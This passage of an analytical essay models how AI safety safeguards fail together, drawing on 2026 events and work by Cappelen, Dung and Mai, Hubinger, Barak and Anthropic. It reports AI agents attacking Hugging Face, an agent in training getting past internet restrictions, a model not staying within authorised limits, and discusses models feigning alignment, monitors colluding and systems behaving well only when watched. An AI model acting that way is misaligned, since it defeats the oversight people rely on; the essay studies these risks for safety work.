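Incompetence is therefore a plausible reason to expect companies and governments to fail together, but the COVID-19 case doesn't show that the link is as strong as Soares thinks. The case also provides little evidence about whether alignment is technically hard, since that depends on how AI systems work and not on how well people are organised.

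### Accidents that lead to a ban

Cappelen and colleagues think a ban would require decision-makers to believe that AI is extremely dangerous, to judge that the danger outweighs the benefits, and to coordinate with their rivals. An accident could help by convincing people of the danger and by giving rival governments something obvious to agree on, such as a ban on the capability that caused it.

Larger accidents are less likely to happen but more likely to cause a ban. Suppose that small, medium and large accidents have probabilities of 50%, 10% and 1%, and that 2%, 20% and 80% are their chances of causing a ban if they happen. They then add 1, 2 and 0.8 percentage points to the probability of a ban, or a little under 4% in total. Cappelen and colleagues add that an accident will lead to a ban only if people can see that an AI system caused it and that a small change to the system would not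 have prevented it. Otherwise people will blame human error, or correct the fault and carry on.

Harm from a technology has sometimes halted its development, but not always. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island nearly stopped the construction of nuclear plants in the United States, although it injured nobody. That effect wore off, and two new reactors in Georgia began operating in 2023 and 2024. Air pollution kills about seven million people a year and car accidents kill more than a million, but neither has led to a similar halt. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that no accident has shaped a technology for anything like the thousands of years they consider.

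If accidents are more common when alignment is hard, this route makes governance more likely to work where alignment fails, so the two failures are negatively correlated. Cappelen and colleagues also describe the reverse effect, in which researchers keep making AI systems more powerful as long as the systems remain safe, so success removes the pressure for restrictions. Little is lost if the systems really are safe. In a silent hard world, the systems only appear safe, and the same lack of pressure leaves people unprotected.

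Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred propose another trigger in *Automation and its Discontents*, a comment on the paper. They argue that rapid automation could cause enough social unrest to tip politics in favour of a ban on research into more capable AI. Fast progress might then be better for safety than gradual progress, because it would cause more unrest. People notice losing their jobs whether or not AI systems hide their faults, so unrest could produce a ban even in a silent hard world.

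In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues say they know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation in any field. The Luddites failed to stop textile machinery in nineteenth-century England, and unrest usually brings only temporary delays. New Jersey is a partial exception, since it still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol under a law inspired by worries about automation. Even if workers in Europe won a ban, China and the United States could continue automating, and their faster economic growth would tempt other countries to abandon restrictions.

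Their last objection is that fast automation creates a point of no return, because AI becomes harder to remove as an economy uses it more widely. They are unsure whether this outweighs the stronger public support for a ban. The objection applies more to a ban on using AI than to the ban that Sterri and Skjelbred want, which would stop research into greater capabilities and leave existing systems in place. But angry workers may care more about the systems that have already replaced them. A government that wanted to calm these workers might protect certain jobs, as New Jersey did, without restricting the training of dangerous models.

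### When a ban fails

Grossi starts from the same kind of accident when he argues that a collapsed ban would leave oversight weaker. He compares the lost years of research with nuclear power, where accidents reduced funding for new kinds of reactor, so operators still use older designs that are less safe than those researchers might have developed.

Whether a ban is worth attempting depends on how much harm a failed ban does. Suppose oversight has a 40% chance of working if nobody tries for a ban, and a ban has a 20% chance of lasting. If a collapsed ban reduces the chance of successful oversight to 30%, the attempt raises the chance of survival to 20% + 80% × 30% = 44%. If the chance of successful oversight falls to 20% instead, the chance of survival falls to 36%. If it falls to 25%, the chance of survival is 40% with or without the attempt.

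The damage would be smaller if the restrictions exempted safety research, because methods of control could then keep improving. Grossi's scenario assumes that funding falls for all AI research, which is plausible after a public panic, but a ban need not cause it. He also suggests that a powerful AI built after a failed ban might conclude from the historical record that humanity is a threat to it. That is more speculative, since it requires the AI to value its own existence and to hold the attempted ban against people.

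Both versions add another positive correlation, between the failure of a ban and the failure of the remaining safeguards. As a result, an accident could be harmful in the long run even if it provoked the response that Cappelen and colleagues hope for.

### The responses of 2026

In February 2026, before the year's best-known incidents, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The earlier calculation predicts this, since a company without a lead has too much to lose by slowing down alone.

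The mood changed after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The next day, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the frontier seemed "sort of paused", although the companies had no formal agreement to slow down. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve its models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he also cited the Hugging Face attack.

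OpenAI paused again in late September, after an agent in training got past restrictions on internet access. On 28 September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Governments did less. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it has no legal force. Trump refused to slow the industry down (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). States have led AI regulation in the United States (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). California's governor signed a law on the most advanced models in September 2025, before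 any of these incidents, and Illinois also has a new law.

The calls for restraint have continued since October. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* on 24 November that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI had proposed coordinating a slowdown around perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. At about that time, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and a report on AI speeding up AI research had alarmed many people in the industry. Neither involved a misbehaving system, so evidence of rapid progress may be enough to prompt proposals for restraint.

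In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) argued that the risks depend on the choices of the people who build and govern AI. He also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long and expensive stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a large dataset, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, with more than 100 others to follow, though smaller research projects continued. A few hours after Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how far beyond human intelligence AI should go.

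Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. He wants the law to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

Critics doubt that these measures amount to much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check the new one. The newsletter accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic mentioned one of more than a month in a stock market filing on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short, since the waits would add only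 84 days even if it took six more generations of models to reach a critical level of capability. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's strategy of leading by example requires it to stay near the front, which encourages others to race.

AI companies also kept releasing products. Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, and thezvi's *AI #196* mentions OpenAI's release of Astra 6.2 later that month. That was about two months after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

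### What one loud year can show

Most of the strongest responses of 2026 followed visible incidents, so they are evidence of what companies do after a warning but not of what they would do without one. The responses were also about as strong as Cappelen and colleagues would predict. The attack on Hugging Face did little tangible damage, and companies could attribute many of the failures to weak controls they knew how to improve. They fixed the controls and resumed work, and no government imposed a ban.

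Anthropic's delay seems to be only a partial exception. Amodei says that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted it, but two months earlier he had cited the Hugging Face attack when he called for a slowdown. A company in a silent hard world would have had no such attack to learn from. Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June is a better exception because it came before the summer's incidents. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying the company probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Companies can therefore show restraint without a public accident, although Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause at about the same time.

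Companies also responded faster than governments. Voluntary pauses began within weeks of the July attack, while Amodei was still proposing principles for a federal law at the end of November. But a pause by one company is least useful in worlds where the safety tax is high. The year's events give some support to the premise that companies notice and react, but much less to the premise that governments can make all of them accept a high safety tax.

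Governance may therefore be correlated negatively with alignment and positively with early warning. Suppose again that the easy, loud hard and silent hard worlds have probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%. Suppose also that alignment works only in easy worlds, that disaster follows if alignment and governance both fail, and that the chance of strict enough limits on AI in each world is as follows:

| Kind of world | Probability | Chance of strict limits | Contribution to the risk |
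|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Loud hard | 10% | 60% | 4% |
| Silent hard | 10% | 10% | 9% |

Strict limits are more likely where alignment fails (35%) than where it works (20%), because the visible danger in loud hard worlds provokes a response. The total risk is 13%, slightly lower than the 15.4% you would get by multiplying the 20% chance that alignment fails by the 77% overall chance that limits are absent. But more than two thirds of the remaining risk comes from silent hard worlds, where the danger isn't visible, so even a perfect response to every visible danger would reduce the total only to 9%.

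These figures are illustrations, and the one for silent hard worlds is the least certain because 2026 provides almost no evidence about it. That figure could be higher if restrictions depended on what AI systems can do instead of on whether they have misbehaved. A limit on perplexity or a fixed waiting period after each new model would work this way, since both would apply even to a system that had never failed a test. Somebody would still need to pass and enforce these rules without an emergency.

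Amodei's proposed law also depends partly on tests. Diario TI reports that it would block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without a matching improvement in safety, and that the essay sets no specific thresholds. In a silent hard world, regulators could see that a model had crossed a threshold, but the tests would also suggest that its safety had improved enough to let it through.

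## What should people do differently if safeguards fail together?

Suppose a developer already has the four safeguards from the mixture model, which all fail together 8.2% of the time when hard worlds have a probability of 20%. The developer can add a fifth and has three candidates, each of which fails 24% of the time overall.

| Fifth safeguard | Fails in hard worlds | Fails in easy worlds | All five fail |
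|---|---|---|---|
| Like the other four | 80% | 10% | 6.6% |
| Equally reliable everywhere | 24% | 24% | 2.0% |
| Better in hard worlds | 10% | 27.5% | 0.8% |

A fifth safeguard matters only if the other four have failed, and when they have, the world is hard 99.9% of the time. Its value therefore depends almost entirely on how often it fails in hard worlds. Even with a fifth safeguard that failed 79% of the time in every world, the chance of all five failing would be 6.5%, slightly lower than with another one like the first four.

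For this reason, Dung and Mai advise that research should often favour methods that fail under different conditions from other methods, even if they fail more often. The advice depends on which safeguards are already in place. A developer with none should choose the safeguard with the lowest failure rate, so the 79% safeguard would be a bad choice.

It also assumes that the new method can work alongside the old ones. Dung and Mai point out that training on human or AI ratings combines easily with adjustments to a model's internal representations, whereas "Scientist AI" might not be compatible with the other methods. If adopting a method equally reliable everywhere meant giving up three of the four existing safeguards, the new method and the remaining safeguard would both fail 5.8% of the time, which is still less often than the original four would all fail. Giving up all four would raise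 the risk to 24%.

### Looking for safeguards that work in hard worlds

One safeguard that might remain reliable when behavioural tests fail is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, suggests this in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He expects behavioural tests to become less useful as models improve, because a more capable model can pretend more convincingly to be aligned. But it may not get any better at avoiding thoughts about pretending.

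Dung and Mai are less hopeful about one version of this idea, representation engineering, because they worry that training a model against signs of deception could teach it to deceive better. Reading a model's internal activity without training on the results would avoid this, but a model that learned early to deceive might still trick the people monitoring it.

Adding more monitors might help too. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argues in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) that current models have "bounded misalignment", meaning they misunderstand instructions, cut corners or pursue a task too eagerly, but don't secretly pursue an unrelated goal of their own. He concludes that a monitor won't conspire with the model it watches, so extra monitoring can catch more failures. Three monitors that each miss 20% of failures would together miss 0.8% if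 their mistakes are independent, but still 20% if they collude.

Extra monitors are therefore most useful if Barak is right about the kind of world we are in, and of little use if AI systems scheme together. Even without collusion, copies of one model make similar mistakes, so the true figure would probably be above 0.8%.

A safeguard that works better in hard worlds is harder to find. Political restrictions might be such a safeguard in loud hard worlds, but probably not in silent ones.

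### Improving the safeguards that already exist

The developer could also improve one of the original four safeguards, or try to make hard worlds less likely, for example by slowing the race between companies. The best choice depends on whether any one safeguard is enough or all four have to work.

| Change | Points of risk saved if any one is enough | Points saved if all four must work |
|---|---|---|
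| Cut one safeguard's failure rate in hard worlds from 80% to 70% | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| Halve one safeguard's failure rate in easy worlds, from 10% to 5% | 0.004 | 2.9 |
| Make hard worlds one percentage point less likely | 0.4 | 0.7 |

If one working safeguard is enough, the developer should concentrate on hard worlds, where the other three safeguards all fail 51% of the time. In easy worlds, they all fail only once in a thousand cases, so improving the fourth hardly ever matters. But if all four have to work, safety is almost impossible in hard worlds, and improvements help mainly in easy ones. People who agree about the probabilities could therefore recommend opposite projects if they disagree about how many safeguards have to work.

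Making hard worlds less likely helps in both cases. How difficult this is depends on which condition makes a world hard. Governments and companies can affect how fast AI progresses and how fiercely they compete, but they can't change how an AI's values naturally generalise. Dung and Mai think political influence over the pace of development could be enormously valuable, because extreme or sudden gains in capability threaten so many of the methods they studied.

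### Which worlds should people prepare for?

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth argues that people should prepare for hard worlds because they will probably survive the others anyway. The "any one is enough" column supports this argument. The usual reply is that if failure in a hard world is nearly certain, effort there is wasted, and people should work on problems that are difficult but solvable.

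To compare the two positions, we need to know how much difference effort makes at each level of difficulty. A common assumption is that a safeguard's probability of failure, f, follows an S-shaped curve as effort increases. A little extra effort then reduces f in proportion to f × (1 − f), so it helps most when the failure rate is 50% and very little when it is near 0% or 100%.

But the improvement prevents a disaster only if the other safeguards fail. With n safeguards that each fail with probability f, the others all fail with probability f to the power n − 1, so the benefit is proportional to:

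fⁿ × (1 − f)

This is largest when f = n / (n + 1). With one safeguard, the best worlds to prepare for are those where it fails 50% of the time. With four, they are those where each fails 80% of the time. The table compares equally likely worlds, with the best in each row set to 100.

| Failure rate of each safeguard | 10% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of effort with one safeguard | 36 | 100 | 64 | 19 | 4 |
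| Benefit of effort with four safeguards | 0.1 | 38 | 100 | 50 | 12 |

So both sides are partly right. Having several safeguards is a reason to prepare for harder worlds than you would with one, because the easier worlds are already well protected. But the benefit of preparing still falls sharply once failure is almost certain. This assumes an S-shaped curve, which might be wrong for the hardest problems, where years of work could achieve nothing until somebody has a new idea.

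Which safeguards are useful may also depend on how hard alignment is. If systems only pretend to be safe, *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* recommends that researchers develop better oversight and interpretability, and that governments give the leading projects time to use them. If alignment is as hard as pessimists think, even decades of intense research may not be enough.

That is a reason to do less alignment research for the hardest worlds, but not to give up on them. Suppose that in such a world three alignment methods each fail 99% of the time, while an international agreement to stop fails 80% of the time. If effort raises each one's chance of success along the same S-shaped curve, effort on the agreement does 20 times as much good as the same effort on one of the methods.

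Someone who thinks most worlds are hopeless might instead plan for the few that aren't. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* compares this to a player of the card game Magic who knows that most possible games are lost but keeps looking for a way to win. The post warns that people with this attitude may start assuming "comfortable improbabilities". A researcher might assume that progress will be gradual, tests will reveal any danger and governments will act, because the plan needs all three. If each has a probability of 30%, all three hold in 2.7% of worlds if they are independent and in 30% if they are perfectly correlated. Correlation therefore makes it less wasteful to plan for a world where several optimistic premises hold.

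A third proposal is to spread people across every level of alignment difficulty. *saturating the difficulty levels of alignment* argues that a researcher may ignore an approach because it looks doomed or excessive, and that if everyone does this, nobody will have tried the approach in the world where it would have worked. The figures in the table are about small additions of effort, so they don't contradict this. If hundreds of people already work on the worlds that look best, the next person may do more good working on other worlds.

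### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sets out a plan for companies that don't know how hard AI safety is. It describes what Anthropic would do in each of three scenarios.

| Scenario | How hard safety is | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing methods, such as training on human and AI ratings, are largely enough | Speed up beneficial uses, reduce near-term harms and help policymakers with wider social risks |
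| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it | Identify the risks, then find and spread safe ways to train powerful systems |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system much more capable than people | Gather evidence that safety methods can't prevent catastrophe and warn the world not to build such systems |

Anthropic expects its research to matter most in the intermediate scenario, much like the argument for working on problems of moderate difficulty. It calls its approach a portfolio because the same research could serve a different purpose in each scenario. Better safety methods would produce useful systems in the optimistic scenario and prevent disaster in the intermediate one. In the pessimistic scenario, their failure would be evidence that the problem cannot be solved.

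The company also acknowledges that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. It therefore says that people should act as though they may be in a pessimistic scenario unless they have enough evidence that they aren't. This rule is demanding because people can't tell from a year without incidents whether AI is easy to make safe or the systems are hiding their faults.

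The portfolio also has a drawback, which is more serious in the pessimistic scenario. Anthropic argues that safety researchers need to work with the most advanced models, since the most serious problems may not appear in weaker ones. Building those models does little harm in the optimistic scenario, but in the pessimistic one it brings the danger closer. Anthropic recognises the trade-off and says it must avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. The portfolio is a good choice only if what researchers learn from advanced models outweighs the time lost by building them.

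### What is it worth to know which world we are in?

Anthropic makes it a top priority to learn which scenario is real. The analyst who surveyed 42 people about AI risk in 2022 similarly recommended that funders spend much more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or low-risk world, because the average risk doesn't help anyone design a response. This recommendation holds even if the analyst's disputed estimate of 1.6% is wrong, as long as the risk differs a lot between worlds and people would act differently if they knew which one they were in.

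An example shows how much the knowledge could be worth. In the mixture model, all four safeguards fail in 41% of hard worlds. Suppose a long pause in AI development would reduce that to 11%, but would have downsides as bad as a 10-percentage-point increase in catastrophe risk, in hard and easy worlds alike. Suppose also that an audit like the one in the earlier example detects 60% of hard worlds and raises a false alarm in 5% of easy ones.

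| Policy | Risk and cost combined, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Always pause | 12.2 |
| Never pause | 8.2 |
| Pause if the audit finds a problem | 6.2 |
| Pause only in hard worlds, with perfect knowledge | 4.2 |

Pausing without any information isn't worth it, because 80% of the time there is no problem for the pause to solve. Perfect knowledge saves 4 points, and even the imperfect audit saves 2, twice as much as cutting one safeguard's failure rate in hard worlds from 80% to 70%.

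Information is useful only if it could change the decision. If pausing lost more than 30 points, nobody would choose it even in a hard world, so the audit would be useless. If pausing lost 2 points, it would be worthwhile without an audit, and perfect knowledge would save only another 1.6 points.

This kind of research is especially valuable when safeguards fail together, because one discovery about a condition they share changes the outlook for all of them. If each failed for its own reasons, researchers would have to study them one at a time. Researchers can look for shared conditions by deliberately creating misaligned models, called model organisms. According to Transformer, one aim is to learn how easily misalignment appears, since a fault that is easy to produce in the laboratory is likely to be common elsewhere.

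Evidence can make one kind of hard world less likely without changing the odds of others much, as Hubinger's estimates show. In early 2024, he gave a 5–10% chance that a catastrophic problem would arise just from pretraining larger models. By late 2025, he had lowered this to 1–5% because models had grown substantially and the problem hadn't appeared. But he had always worried more about training systems on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, which could reward them for gathering money and influence. He had put that risk at 20–25%, and in 2025 it still concerned him most because companies had done little training of this kind.

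He uses his colleague Chris Olah's scale of alignment difficulty, on which the problem might be like building a steam engine or like the Apollo programme. He thinks the steam engine is the right comparison if developers only have to train away faults they can easily detect, but he doesn't think the evidence has ruled out Apollo.

### Which observations would change people's minds?

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether evidence could settle such disagreements (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). It brought together 11 experts in relevant fields who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They read, argued and made forecasts for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

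The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Many participants said the other side's arguments weren't why they had changed their estimates. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. One of the best was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. The strongest cruxes included whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics wanted real demonstrations more than theoretical arguments. The worried group would be reassured if years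 of progress passed without such a finding.

The worried group and the sceptics mostly wanted different evidence. The worried group's best questions were about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and harmful attempts by AI to gain power. A laboratory result showing that alignment is harder than expected might therefore further worry people who are already worried but do little to persuade anyone else.

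Arithmetic is another reason shared evidence may not bring people together. Suppose both groups agree that a discovery is ten times as likely in worlds heading for catastrophe as in other worlds. The worried group's estimate should then rise from 20% to 71%, and the sceptics' from 0.12% to 1.2%. The ratio between their estimates falls from 167 to 60, but the gap in percentage points more than triples.

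The groups disagreed on questions that resemble the optimistic premises, including how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. They largely agreed that powerful AI would arrive by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. But the sceptics didn't expect AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future until 2450, while the worried group expected this by 2045. The groups gave fairly similar probabilities that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes within the next thousand years, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. Much of their disagreement about this century is therefore about how quickly AI will have these effects.

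Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask how the cruxes were correlated, though they note that the answers are unlikely to be independent. Several small cruxes could add up to a large change in people's views if they depend on different conditions, but the first answer provides most of the information if they all depend on one shared condition.

### When a remedy for one danger worsens another

In the mixture model, a new safeguard can't increase the risk, because it only multiplies the existing probability of failure by a number no greater than one. In his essay, Barak explains that this is too simple, because a measure against one kind of disaster can make another more likely. The kinds he describes include catastrophic misuse of AI, loss of control over it, a few people using it to seize power, and authoritarian countries gaining power over democracies.

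Barak's main example is the choice between controlling AI and distributing it widely. To prevent misuse, a government might let only trusted organisations use the most advanced models, and restrict research and open models. But this would concentrate power in those organisations. Wide distribution would let courts, legislators, journalists and citizens use strong AI to hold the powerful to account, but criminals could use it too. Barak thinks neither extreme is likely to end well. He prefers narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks.

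To include this, the model needs at least two kinds of disaster and an effect of each measure on both. For illustration, suppose the 8.2% covers misuse and loss of control, the chance of a disastrous concentration of power is 5%, and the two kinds of disaster never happen together.

| Measure | Misuse or loss of control | Concentration of power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2% | 5% | 13.2% |
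| Broad restrictions on access | 2.0% | 15% | 17.0% |
| Narrow restrictions | 4.1% | 6% | 10.1% |

Broad restrictions work as well against misuse and loss of control as the fifth safeguard that was equally reliable everywhere, yet they increase the total risk. They would reduce it if they added less than 6.2 points to the chance of a concentration of power. Someone who ignores the risk of a concentration of power will always favour the strictest measure, and someone who considers only that risk will always oppose it.

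Measures can also change which kind of world we are in. Barak argues that models used only inside laboratories and government agencies can fail silently, whereas millions of users and independent researchers would notice problems in a public model. If so, secrecy could turn a loud hard world into a silent one. In the earlier example of governance, strict limits on AI were absent in 40% of loud hard worlds and 90% of silent ones, and each kind had a probability of 10%. If secrecy made half of the loud hard worlds silent, the total risk would rise from 13% to 15.5%.

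Barak works for OpenAI, which benefits from releasing its models widely, although he says the opinions are his own. His argument about outside scrutiny is also weaker for systems that behave well whenever people are watching, because having more users wouldn't necessarily expose them.

If AI does turn out badly, he guesses that there won't be a single cause. He calls this scenario a "hot mess". In one version, people blame AI for job losses, and opposition slows the construction of data centres. A terrorist group then uses AI in a serious attack, and the American government panics and reserves new models for laboratories and national security. China stops releasing its models openly and begins a secret programme, until one side thinks it has a temporary advantage and strikes first. The restriction on new models would count as successful governance in the earlier calculations, but in this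 story it helps cause the disaster.

Barak thinks the best argument for a pause is that it would give safety research time to catch up. But if companies paused only the training of new models, they might compete harder to sell the existing ones. A pause could also protect the leading companies from new rivals, and inspections intrusive enough to enforce it could concentrate power. Barak still thinks a pause with reliable verification should be among the options.

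Barak recommends several measures that would help in most of his scenarios, including better technical safety, stronger defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, laws against using AI for surveillance or seizing power, and strong AI tools for the bodies that oversee governments. Technical safety may help in fewer scenarios than he suggests, because a system that reliably does what its operators want could also help them seize power. He doesn't want AI systems to prevent this by disobeying, because they would often lack the context to judge and he thinks people should make such decisions. The benefit of making AI more obedient therefore depends partly on whether courts, legislators and the press can keep its operators in check.
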